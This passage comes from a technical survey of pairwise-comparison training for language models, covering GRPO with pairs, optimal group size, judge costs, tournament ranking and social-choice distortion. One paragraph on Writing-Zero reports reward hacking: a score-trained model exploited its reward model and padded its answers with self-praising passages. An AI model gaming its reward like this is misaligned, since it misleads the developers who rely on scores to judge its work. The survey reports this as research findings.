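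It is unclear whether that extra weight helps. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation over the plain success rate. With only one prompt, both objectives have the same optimum, and a flexible enough model could reach the optimum on every prompt under either objective. The choice matters when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, or when training stops early.

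### "It Takes Two"

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue for training with pairs in *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update follows the average gradient of the right answers minus the average gradient of the wrong ones. DPO does the same with one answer of each kind. On this view, GRPO works because it contrasts good answers with bad ones, and a larger group only makes the estimate of that contrast less noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) had already described GRPO as a weighted contrastive loss.

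Wu and colleagues add that the subtraction can reduce noise if the gradients of right and wrong answers are positively correlated, which they expect because both answers come from the same model and prompt. However, GRPO subtracts one average from the other with a coefficient of one. If the two gradients are equally noisy, this reduces noise only when their correlation exceeds one half. The paper does not report measuring this correlation.

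#### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

GRPO with pairs resembles DPO, but less closely than the subtitle suggests. Wu and colleagues define a contrastive loss as one whose gradient favours positive examples over negative ones, with coefficients that depend on the method. For right-or-wrong rewards, even REINFORCE with a fixed baseline between 0 and 1 fits this definition. DPO differs from the other methods that fit it in its particular weights, its reference model and its recorded data, and GRPO with pairs shares none of these. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data and call their method an online variant.

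The two methods also treat length differently. The paper's version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, while DPO uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the winner has 100 tokens and the loser 400, GRPO gives each token of the loser a quarter of the weight of each token of the winner.

Group size affects more than the noise. Wu and colleagues themselves prove that the expected advantage is r − p for pairs and (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) for very large groups. They treat the extra factor as a design choice and leave open whether it helps. But the factor varies from prompt to prompt, so the two settings have different objectives when there are many prompts.

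The success of pairs is also weak evidence for the contrastive view over the older view that the group supplies a baseline. Wu and colleagues say that a group of two should be infeasible on the older view, because statistics from two samples are unstable. But one other response is enough for an unbiased leave-one-out baseline. They also cite a classical result that normalising with two samples can give values with infinite variance. That result concerns the sample mean divided by its estimated error, whereas GRPO's advantages for a pair can only be −1, 0 or 1, so their variance is finite.

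*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and approximates the loss for pairs with DPO's logistic loss, using the policy that generated the responses as the reference model. This gives the right direction for the first update on a new batch, when the policy and the reference model are identical, so m = 0 and every untied pair has the same weight. If training reuses the batch, the logistic weight starts to change with m, while Wu and colleagues' objective stays linear in the probability ratios until clipping takes effect. Because each new batch resets m to zero, the weights never reflect how far the policy has moved over the whole run, unlike in DPO.

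#### The experiments

Wu and colleagues trained three models on mathematics, using groups of 2 and groups of 16 responses. They used two sets of about 7,500 questions, one from MATH and one from DAPO-Math-17k, and trained for ten passes through the questions. They tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, averaged here over the five benchmarks.

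| Model and training questions | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, 2 | Hours, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

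Pairs used 150,000 responses in each run, compared with 1.2 million for groups of 16. Wu and colleagues calculate that pairs kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. Pairs achieved about 94% of the improvement in mean accuracy, which is still very good for an eighth of the responses.

Pairs do not quite match groups of 16, although Wu and colleagues described the two settings as on par in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that pairs match or exceed groups of 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. In the detailed scores, pairs had lower mean accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, but they were ahead in 14 of 25 on the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

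The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of group size. Each update used 512 responses in both settings, from 256 prompts with pairs and 32 prompts with groups of 16. Training with pairs therefore made about an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate for pairs eightfold to compensate. The results show that this combination works well. An additional test without the division compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and found similar learning curves. The theory predicts this, because without the division training follows ∇p at every group size, up to a constant factor.

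The most obvious worry about pairs is that they may miss right answers to hard questions. Wu and colleagues argue that, for the same total number of responses, many small groups are at least as likely to produce a right answer as one large group, provided the success rate does not fall below its starting value. But the totals differed in their main experiments, where each question got 20 responses over ten passes with pairs and 160 with groups of 16. If the success rate on a question stayed at 5%, the chance of seeing any right answer would be 64% with pairs and more than 99.9% with groups of 16.

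Some of the saved computation could be used for more attempts. In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues replaced uninformative pairs with new samples, and training with pairs then reached a higher score than training with groups of 16, in less time. They also report that pairs worked well for geometry problems with images and for writing code. All of these tasks had verifiable rewards, so the experiments do not show how pairs perform with a preference model or with graded scores, where keeping only the sign of the reward difference discards information.

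*Search-E1* (2026) found that smaller groups hurt performance in a different setting, training a 3-billion-parameter model to reason with the help of a search engine. Reducing the group from five responses to three lowered the result by 0.9 points, because the responses in a group of three more often all succeeded or all failed. Part of that loss may be specific to the method, which also uses groups with both successes and failures to find examples for a separate stage of training.

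## Larger groups and the cost of comparing every pair

When a group has more than two responses, the average label of a response depends only on how many of the others it beats. Let n_i be the number of wins of response i, with a tie as half a win. Its losses then number G − 1 − n_i, so

A_i = (n_i − (G − 1 − n_i)) / (G − 1) = 2n_i / (G − 1) − 1.

This quantity is a *centred rank*. It runs from −1 for a response that loses every comparison to 1 for one that wins them all, and its average over the group is zero. Four responses in a strict order win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, so their advantages are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1.

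Scores can supply the verdicts too, with the higher score winning. In that case, as Yu points out, any change to the scores that keeps their order leaves the centred ranks unchanged. GRPO's advantages stay the same only if all the scores in the group shift by a constant or stretch by a common factor. The difference matters when scores bunch together:

| Score | GRPO advantage | Centred rank |
|---|---|---|
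| 9.0 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 8.9 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 8.8 | 0.54 | −0.33 |
| 2.0 | −1.73 | −1.00 |

GRPO raises the probability of the third response nearly as much as that of the first, while centred ranks lower it. Ranks are preferable if the reward scale is unreliable. But if the three good responses are equally good, ranking them only adds noise.

A preference model's pairwise comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. If, among three responses, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each wins once and all three advantages are zero, as if they had tied.

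### A group as an average over pairs

The group's estimate of the gradient is the average of A_i ∇log π(y_i|x). Writing out each A_i turns this into a sum over ordered pairs, in which the comparison of y_i with y_j appears twice, once from each side. Since c(y_j, y_i) = −c(y_i, y_j), the two terms combine, and the estimate becomes the average, over all pairs in the group, of

½c(y_i, y_j) × [∇log π(y_i|x) − ∇log π(y_j|x)].

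This is the update for a single pair from the previous section. A group of four therefore gives the average of six pair updates.

Such an average is a *U-statistic*, the average of a symmetric function of two observations over every pair in a sample. Zhou and colleagues proved that GRPO's gradient has this form when the algorithm skips the division by the standard deviation. Their version uses the score difference r_i − r_j in place of the label c(y_i, y_j), but the algebra relies only on this term changing sign when the two responses are swapped, so the result also holds for labels.

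The extra pairs reduce the variance of the update without changing its expected value, which is still g, the frozen-copy gradient. For example, suppose A, B and C are equally likely, A beats both others, and B beats C. The table gives the variance of the gradient estimate for one prompt, measured as its expected squared distance from the true gradient with respect to the three logits.

| Responses | Pairs compared | Comparisons | Variance |
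|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | two separate pairs | 2 | 0.117 |
| 4 | all | 6 | 0.060 |
| 16 | eight separate pairs | 8 | 0.029 |
| 16 | all | 120 | 0.009 |
| 240 | 120 separate pairs | 120 | 0.002 |

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses cuts the variance to less than a third of what the same responses give when split into eight separate pairs. However, those 120 comparisons would reduce the variance much further if each involved two new responses.

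Zhou and colleagues' finding that large groups nearly match an ideal baseline applies to scores but not to labels. With labels, the natural ideal is a method that uses every response's exact win margin, and in this example the group's variance stays about 25% above that ideal however large the group becomes. This is because an unusual set of opponents affects the labels of different responses differently. For example, a group that happens to contain many copies of B lowers C's average and raises A's. With scores, an unusual set of opponents shifts all the advantages by nearly the same amount, and this shared shift mostly cancels.

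### How large should a group be?

If the number of responses per update is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give an exact formula for this trade-off. With B prompts and G responses to each, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt, while c₂ and c₃ measure the randomness of the responses to a single prompt. Let N = BG be the total number of responses. Replacing B with N/G gives

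c₁G/N + c₂/N + c₃/(N(G − 1)).

The first term grows with G and the last one shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁),

which does not depend on N. Zhou and colleagues had earlier obtained √(c₃/c₁) from an upper bound on the error.

Gong and colleagues estimated the ratio c₃/c₁ on five tasks after 150 training steps, using only the last few layers of each model. The ratio was about 7 for converting numbers between bases, 291 for the school problems in GSM8K and 507 for the harder DAPO-Math-17k. These values imply best group sizes of about 4, 18 and 24. A group that is too small adds more error than one that is too large by the same amount, because the extra error is proportional to (G − G*)²/(G − 1). If the best size is 18, a group of 9 adds about three times as much error as a group of 27. The best size also changes during training, so they estimate the ratio again about every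 50 steps from a separate sample. They report that models trained this way consistently beat models trained with a fixed group size, with a modest increase in training time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea directly by training with six group sizes from 4 to 128. On GSM8K, with 1,024 responses per update and five runs for each size, groups of 32 had the highest accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, though most differences were not statistically significant. On MATH, with a larger model and one run per setting, the best size was 64 for two budgets and 128 for the largest. At the smallest budget, accuracy ranged only from 74.9% to 78.2% across group sizes. Accuracy seems to change fairly little near the best group size, so a rough choice may be good enough.

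#### Adding the cost of the judge

Both papers derived their results for scores. The decomposition behind the error's three terms holds for any U-statistic, so the error with labels has the same terms but different constants. A larger problem is that the papers count only the computation used to generate responses. Scoring N responses takes N evaluations at any group size, whereas comparing every pair within groups of G takes N(G − 1)/2 comparisons.

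Suppose that responses were free and only comparisons cost anything. A budget of M comparisons would then cover B = 2M/(G(G − 1)) prompts, and the error would be

[c₁G(G − 1) + c₂(G − 1) + c₃] / (2M).

This increases with G, so the best group size would be two if only comparisons had a cost. In practice, responses cost something too, and the best size lies in between. Under Gong and colleagues' estimates for GSM8K, the best size would fall from 18 to about 5 if each comparison cost a tenth as much as a response. Those estimates come from right-or-wrong scores, so the figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that a group size tuned for a cheap verifier may be much too large for an expensive judge.

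### Dividing win rates by their standard deviation

A developer can feed win rates into standard GRPO code, which normalises them by the group's standard deviation. Four responses in a strict order have win rates of 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.745, so the division gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This does little harm if the verdicts always form a strict order, because every group of the same size has the same standard deviation and the division only changes the step size.

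Now suppose that A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The win counts are 2, 2, 1 and 1. No ranking fits all these verdicts, because A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, and the centred ranks are accordingly small, at ±1/3. But their standard deviation is also 1/3, so dividing by it gives ±1. Before the division, the average squared advantage was 0.56 for the strict order and 0.11 for this group. Afterwards it is 1 for both, so the uninformative group gets as much weight as the clear one.

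Ties can make this worse. If the judge declares five ties and prefers A to B in the sixth comparison, A gets 1.41 and B gets −1.41. Both values are further from zero than those the best and worst responses get in a strict order.

An ordinary judge can also produce such groups. If the four responses are equally good and the judge in effect flips a coin for each pair, 24 of the 64 possible outcomes have win counts of 2, 2, 1 and 1. Larger groups would damp this noise, but the division removes that benefit. Before the division, coin flips among 16 responses produce centred ranks with a typical size of 0.26, compared with 0.61 for a strict order.

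It also means that the expected update generally no longer equals g, because the divisor depends on the responses the policy produced. Yu instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the scale of the updates stable and preserves the relative weights of the groups within a batch.

### Ways to save comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group of G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for a group of four, 28 for eight, 120 for 16 and 2,016 for 64. Judging each pair in both orders, to guard against a preference for whichever response comes first, doubles these numbers.

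*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using pairwise data to train a judge that scores one response at a time. With eight responses per prompt, this judge makes 8 evaluations. The paper compares it with RRM, a pairwise judge that makes 32 because it compares each response with four sampled opponents. Comparing every pair once would take only 28. Judging took 210 seconds per training step with the IRPM judge and 560 with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. However, this approach again places every response on a single scale. Developers who want to keep pairwise verdicts can collect fewer of them in several ways.

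| Method | Comparisons for 16 responses | Does it estimate the win margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | Yes |
| One random opponent for each response | 8 | Yes |
| One common opponent from the group | 15 | Yes, for the other 15 responses |
| Seeded single elimination | 30 | No |
| One ranking of the whole group | 1 call to the judge | Only if a verdict on two responses does not depend on the rest of the list |

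#### Random subsets

The simplest method is to compare each response with a few others chosen at random. The expected label is still W(y_i), as long as the choice of pairs does not depend on the verdicts or on the content of the responses. But fewer comparisons mean more noise. In the example with A, B and C, comparing 32 random pairs from a group of 16 gives a variance of about 0.016, compared with 0.009 for all 120 pairs and 0.029 for eight separate pairs.

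#### One common opponent: Writing-Zero

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which draws one response at random from the group and compares the others with it. A response gets an advantage of 1 if it beats the drawn response and −1 if it does not, with no further normalisation.

For any response other than the common opponent, the expected label is again the win margin. But all the labels in the group depend on the same randomly drawn opponent. If that opponent is very good, nearly everything loses to it, and adding more responses doesn't help. In the example with A, B and C, a group of 16 with one common opponent has a variance of about 0.046, which is higher than that of the eight separate pairs, although it uses almost twice as many comparisons. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but separate pairs would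 benefit in the same way.

BRPO also departs from the win margin by counting ties as losses. A response that wins 40% of the time, ties 40% and loses 20% has a win margin of 0.2, but its expected advantage under BRPO is −0.2. A response that wins half the time and loses the other half gets 0 on both measures, so BRPO ranks it above the first response even though its win margin is lower.

Second, BRPO discards prompts with lopsided verdicts, which for groups of 16 means those where 13 or more responses get the same label. Jia and colleagues introduced this filter because comparisons with an unusually strong or weak opponent provide little information and may encourage the policy to copy superficial features. The filter probably reduces noise, but it also changes the distribution of opponents, because most of the remaining groups have an opponent of middling quality.

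The method still worked well for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base once with BRPO, using a pairwise judge that writes a critique before its verdict, and once with GRPO, using a reward model that scores each response. They also trained a version of the model that had already been fine-tuned on examples. The table shows results on an in-house set of 211 requests, scored by a separate reward model, and on the public benchmark WritingBench.

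| Starting model | Training | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base | GRPO with scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base | BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | none | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned | GRPO with scores | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | BRPO | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests rank the methods differently. Jia and colleagues attribute the 8.87 to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring, because that model's responses had become largely unreadable. The responses also contained long passages explaining how well they met the request. Such passages from the BRPO model were about a seventh as long, and its responses were 31% shorter overall.

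Human evaluators gave BRPO some support. On 166 items, they preferred the fine-tuned BRPO model to its starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times, and rated the two equal on the rest. They also preferred BRPO to the model trained on scores by 28 to 18, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model. It agreed with human preferences on 57.5% of pairs in one writing test, compared with 64.7% for the reward model, and on 54.8% in another, compared with 62.8%. This could mean that comparisons within a group are harder to exploit than scores. But the two judges also differed in their training data and in whether they wrote critiques, and only BRPO filtered its prompts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pairwise comparison.

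#### Knockout tournaments: ArenaRL

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, rank the responses in a group by a knockout tournament. Their tasks are long ones, such as planning a trip with the help of search tools, for which the quadratic cost of comparing every pair is especially high. The tournament has five steps:

1. The policy writes one response by *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, and samples the others at random.
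2. The judge compares each sampled response with the greedy one, which takes N − 1 comparisons for a group of N. The results give every response a seed.
3. The responses enter a knockout bracket that pairs the highest seed with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. This takes another N − 1 comparisons.
4. A response's rank depends on the round it reached, with its average score from earlier matches breaking ties.
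5. The algorithm converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1, centres them and divides by their standard deviation.

The total is 2N − 2 comparisons, or 30 for a group of 16. Each comparison takes two calls to the judge, one for each order of presentation.

This procedure does not generally estimate the win margin. The average label was unbiased because opponents were random, but here they depend on the seeds and earlier results. The second-best response in a group may receive a poor seed, meet the best one in the first round and finish in the bottom half. The greedy response is not a random draw from the policy either. If the judge follows a strict order and the tournament recovers it, the final advantages are proportional to the centred ranks. Otherwise, a response's expected rank depends on the shape of the bracket as well as on how often it wins.

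The ranking also doesn't show how clear the verdicts were. Zhang and colleagues criticise GRPO with scores because, when the scores in a group are close together, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the judge's noise. A complete ranking has a similar problem, because it spreads the rewards evenly in every group, even when the responses are nearly identical.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the approximation hurts performance by training the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of five tournament designs, using groups of eight. They measured how often the model's travel plans beat reference plans from strong commercial models.

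| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Greedy response as common opponent | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, in which responses with equal records meet | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with a random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded elimination came within half a point of comparing every pair, using half as many comparisons. However, the test has only 250 cases, so sampling error alone is about three points. All five designs improved the model, but the test is too small to rank the best three reliably.

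In the main experiments, ArenaRL used groups of 16 for travel planning and reached a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with scores from the same judge model. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO 25.2%. Pairwise comparison may not explain all of these gaps. The judge saw the model's reasoning and tool use in ArenaRL, but scored only the final answer for GRPO. The win rates on research reports also cover only the cases in which the model finished a valid report. The ArenaRL model did so in 99 of 100 cases and the GRPO model in 17, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 reports.

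Performance rose steadily with group size, from 20.8% for groups of two to 41.8% for groups of 16. This does not contradict the laws above, which apply when the total number of responses is fixed. Zhang and colleagues used eight groups per update for group sizes of both 8 and 16, so doubling the group size also doubled the total number of responses.

#### One ranking of the whole group

A judge that can read all the responses at once can rank them in a single call, and the ranking gives a label for every pair. Yu recommends this because scoring the responses separately would take one call for each. The labels estimate the same win margin if the judge would give the same verdict on any two responses without seeing the others. This condition fails whenever the judge's separate verdicts would form a cycle, because a ranking cannot contain one. Song and colleagues also note that a judge's assessments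 may shift when the set of candidates changes.

In one of Yu's tests, ranking several items at once was almost as accurate as comparing two at a time. A language model judged descriptions of simulated moon landings, for which the true order was known. It was right on 65.7% of pairs when ranking about seven descriptions at a time and on 66.0% when comparing two. A group of 16 full-length answers from a language model may be harder to rank reliably, because the group is larger and each answer is much longer than these descriptions.

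### Correcting for uneven sampling

A plain average of the labels is biased if some pairs are compared more often than others, as happens when a developer favors pairs that look closely matched because those comparisons seem most useful. Suppose a group contains A, B and C, ranked from best to worst. B loses to A and beats C, so its two labels, −1 and +1, should cancel. If the developer always compares A with B but compares B with C only a quarter of the time, B's labels add up to −1 + ¼ = −0.75 on average.

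Dividing each label by the probability of collecting it fixes this. The label for B and C then counts four times when it is collected, and the expected total is −1 + ¼ × 4 = 0. Survey statisticians have used this correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952.

*PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a related problem in training with verifiers, where writing long solutions takes a lot of compute. The method starts 16 solutions, predicts from the opening of each whether it will succeed, and finishes only some. A pair contributes to the gradient only if both solutions are complete, so its weight must be the inverse of the probability of finishing both. If the choices are independent, that probability is the product of the two separate probabilities.

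To check the correction, Nomand and colleagues generated a full set of solutions and then repeated the selection 50,000 times. Finishing solutions selectively, without weights, gave a bias of 0.023 and a mean squared error of 0.050. With weights, the bias fell to 0.002 but the error rose to 0.145, because rarely observed pairs get large weights. The correction can still be worthwhile because random errors tend to average out over many updates, while a bias shifts each update in the same direction. In training, the full method reached an average accuracy of 49.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.1% without the weights. However, a second table in the paper lists a higher gradient error for the unweighted method than for the weighted one, so the evidence on whether weighting increases the error is inconsistent.

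The same correction would work for a judge's comparisons, provided that each pair's chance of selection is positive and known before the judge gives any verdicts. A knockout bracket does not meet this condition, because earlier verdicts determine which responses are compared later. The guarantee also covers only the plain gradient, without clipping or division by the group's standard deviation.

### A test of the comparison budget

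Yu tested using fewer comparisons on simulated control tasks, in which eight attempts start from the same state and a judge can compare them at every time step. The comparisons came from the simulator's true rewards, so they contained no errors. On HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot runs, comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the full set of labels and kept 99% of the final return. Pairing each attempt with one random opponent at every step used about 15% of the labels but kept only 81%. Doing both used about 1.5% and kept 83%.

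The difference arises partly because an attempt's prospects change little within ten steps, so comparisons at neighbouring steps give mostly the same information. It also arises because using a single opponent reduces each advantage to a noisy +1 or −1. On LunarLander, an easier task, every reduced budget kept at least 98% of the return. The result also depends on the algorithm. A variant with an additional network, trained on the same comparisons to judge the starting states, kept only 77% of the return on HalfCheetah when comparing all pairs at every tenth step.

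Yu recommends comparing all pairs at a few points in time. This does not directly apply to language models that treat a whole response as one action, because they have no neighbouring time steps to skip. Skipping prompts instead is possible, but different prompts are not redundant in the way neighbouring time steps are. Comparing all pairs in each group makes sense if generating responses is the main expense, but if the judge is the main expense, the variance calculations above favour small groups on many prompts.

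## What the gradient rewards

An update raises the logit of a response that beats the policy's other responses more often than it loses to them. If the judge makes no mistakes, the size of the increase depends on how common the response is and how often it wins, but not on how much better it is than the responses it beats.

### Order without size

If a hidden score determines the verdicts, the update depends only on the order of the scores, as explained in the section on larger groups. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore produce the same update as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000.

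Yu tested the effect of reward scale in a simulated choice among five options with random rewards, using groups of eight. With the rewards multiplied by 1,000, training on comparisons still settled on the option with the highest average reward in all 20 runs. So did GRPO, whose normalisation cancels the factor. Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO settled on that option in only 14 of the 20 runs.

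The invariance applies only to the quantity the judge compares. If the judge adds up marks for several criteria, transforming each mark can change the order of the totals. A response with marks of 5 and 0 loses to one with 3 and 3, but after squaring the marks it wins by 25 to 18.

The drawback of ignoring size is clearest in Yu's gamble from the section on pairs, where a safe option gives 0 and a risky one usually gives 1 but loses 20 a tenth of the time. The risky option has the lower mean, but its margin against the safe one is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the update favours it and would be the same if the loss were 20 million.

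Scale-normalised GRPO on scores made the same choice in Yu's simulations, but its behaviour depends on the group size. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups the expected advantage approaches the response's average reward minus the policy's average, divided by the standard deviation, which ranks the options by their means again. But the groups must be large enough to regularly contain the rare loss. If the policy picks the risky option half the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no loss, and in those groups the risky option never does worse than the safe one. With comparisons, a larger group doesn't help, because the expected advantage is the win margin at every group size.

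### What a noisy judge reveals

A judge that sometimes changes its mind gives away some information about size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose score is higher by Δr wins with probability σ(Δr), so its expected label is

2σ(Δr) − 1 = (1 − e^(−Δr)) / (1 + e^(−Δr)) = tanh(Δr/2).

| Score gap Δr | Expected label |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.999 |

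For small gaps, tanh(Δr/2) is close to Δr/2, so doubling the gap nearly doubles the credit, and training behaves much like standard RLHF with the scores halved. For large gaps the curve is almost flat, so a gap of 8 gives less than 4% more credit than a gap of 4.

Noise can even reverse the choice in Yu's gamble. If the payoffs are Bradley–Terry scores, the risky option's margin against the safe one is 0.9 × tanh(0.5) − 0.1 × tanh(10) = 0.32, so the update still favours it. But if all the payoffs are 20 times smaller, the margin is 0.9 × tanh(0.025) − 0.1 × tanh(0.5) = −0.02, and the update favours the option with the higher mean. The smaller payoffs make the judge less reliable, and its reliability now varies with the size of the gap. However, a margin of −0.02 takes many comparisons to detect.

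### A shared optimum under the Bradley–Terry model

If each response has one fixed score and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the flattening doesn't change the best policy. Zhang and Ranganath prove this for every h-win rate. The probability that y beats another response y' is σ(r(y) − r(y')), which rises with r(y), and so does any increasing function h of that probability. The response with the highest score is therefore the best choice against every opponent. Maximizing average score, win rate or any other h-win rate gives the same policy, which writes only top-scoring responses. This result doesn't cover Yu's gamble, because the risky option has no fixed score.

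The proof assumes that the policy can reach the best response on every prompt. In practice, training stops before that point, and all prompts share one set of parameters. Suppose the policy writes a better and a worse response equally often on each of two prompts, with a score gap of 8 on the first and 1 on the second. Training on scores weights the first prompt 8 times as heavily as the second, while training on comparisons weights it only 2.2 times as heavily. The two methods improve the prompts at different relative speeds, and if progress on one prompt comes at the expense of the other, they may also end up with different policies.

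With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, average score and win margin have different optimal policies. Suppose the reference model writes the better and the worse response equally often, and the opponent is fixed. By a formula that Zhang and Ranganath derive, the best policy for average score then has log-odds of Δr/β in favour of the better response, where Δr is the score gap between the responses and β is the strength of the penalty. For the win margin, the log-odds are tanh(Δr/2)/β. With β = 1 for scores and β = 0.46 for margins, both policies write the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1. When the gap is 8, the score policy writes it 99.97% of the time and the margin policy only 90%. No pair of β values makes the two policies agree at both gaps.

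Zhang and Ranganath found no clear advantage for either objective when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model under 24 combinations of dataset, judge and penalty strength. Training for plain win rate produced the higher win rate in 14 combinations, and training for log-odds did in the other 10. They concluded that how well the optimisation succeeds matters more than the choice of h.

### Majorities and minorities

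When people disagree, their judgments may not reflect a single scale. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer response A, 40% strongly prefer response B, and everyone votes for the response they prefer. The average label for A is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the update favours A however strongly the minority prefers B.

Some developers collect several verdicts on each pair and keep only the majority verdict. This turns an average of 0.2 into 1, and a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) links this practice to the Copeland rule, a voting method that ranks candidates by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Averaging the verdicts instead corresponds to the Borda rule, which ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to a randomly drawn rival. In training against a frozen copy, the rivals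 come from the current policy.

The two rules can reward different responses. Suppose the policy produces responses P, M and Q equally often, and 51% of people rank them P, M, Q from best to worst, while the other 49% rank them M, Q, P.

| Response | Margin with average labels | Margin with majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| M | 0.33 | 0 |
| Q | −0.34 | −0.67 |

With average labels, the update favours M, which nobody ranks last, over P, which almost half of people rank last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic complaint that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. But M's advantage comes from comparisons with Q. Once the policy stops writing Q, only the comparison with P remains, which M loses on average, so the update shifts towards P, the majority's favourite.

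### Should strength of preference count?

The main argument for counting every verdict equally is that strength of preference is hard to compare between people. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and there is no common unit to convert between them. Equal counting also gives people no reason to exaggerate their preferences.

Scores can be poorly calibrated even when they all come from one judge. In Yu's test with simulated moon landings, the stronger of two language-model judges rated 2,046 descriptions from 0 to 10. It gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs Yu wanted to compare were tied. With ties counted as half right, the scores identified the better description 55% of the time, compared with 66% for direct comparisons.

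A counterargument is that some differences in severity are obvious without a precise unit. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug is far worse than a dull answer, but a lost comparison counts the same for both. Yu warns that comparisons alone give too little weight to rare large losses. The people harmed may also be a small minority. For example, most readers might prefer a shorter answer that omits an allergy warning, and the omission would endanger only a few of them.

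Bare verdicts can also hide whether there is a conflict. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person gives only one verdict, a population indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong feelings, because each response wins half the time in both cases.

Counting verdicts seems a reasonable default for matters like style and clarity, where the stakes are similar for most people. It handles severe harms poorly, and those probably need a separate rule or score.

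### Distortion

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far below the best achievable average utility a policy can fall when it is trained on comparisons. In the paper's model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers a response with utility u to one with utility v with probability σ(k(u − v)). The number k is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people's verdicts follow their utilities. The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of it.

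The earlier 60/40 split shows how the loss arises. Let A be worth 0.2 to the majority and nothing to the minority, and let B be worth 1 to the minority and nothing to the majority. The average utility is 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B. With k = 10, the expected label for A is 0.6 × tanh(1) − 0.4 × tanh(5) = 0.06, so training favours A. With k = 2, it is 0.6 × tanh(0.2) − 0.4 × tanh(1) = −0.19, so training favours B. At the lower k, people with mild preferences vote much less consistently, so the majority's advantage in numbers no longer outweighs the minority's stronger preference.

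#### The unavoidable loss

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/2) / tanh(k/2)

when there are many possible responses. This is about 1.08 for k = 1, 1.31 for k = 2, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5.0 for k = 10. The numerator is the slope of the expected label for tiny differences in utility, and the denominator is its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1. Their ratio measures how much the curve flattens.

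The proof constructs a population in which comparisons reveal nothing:

1. A small minority, a fraction m of the population, values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0.
2. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at a tiny amount ε.
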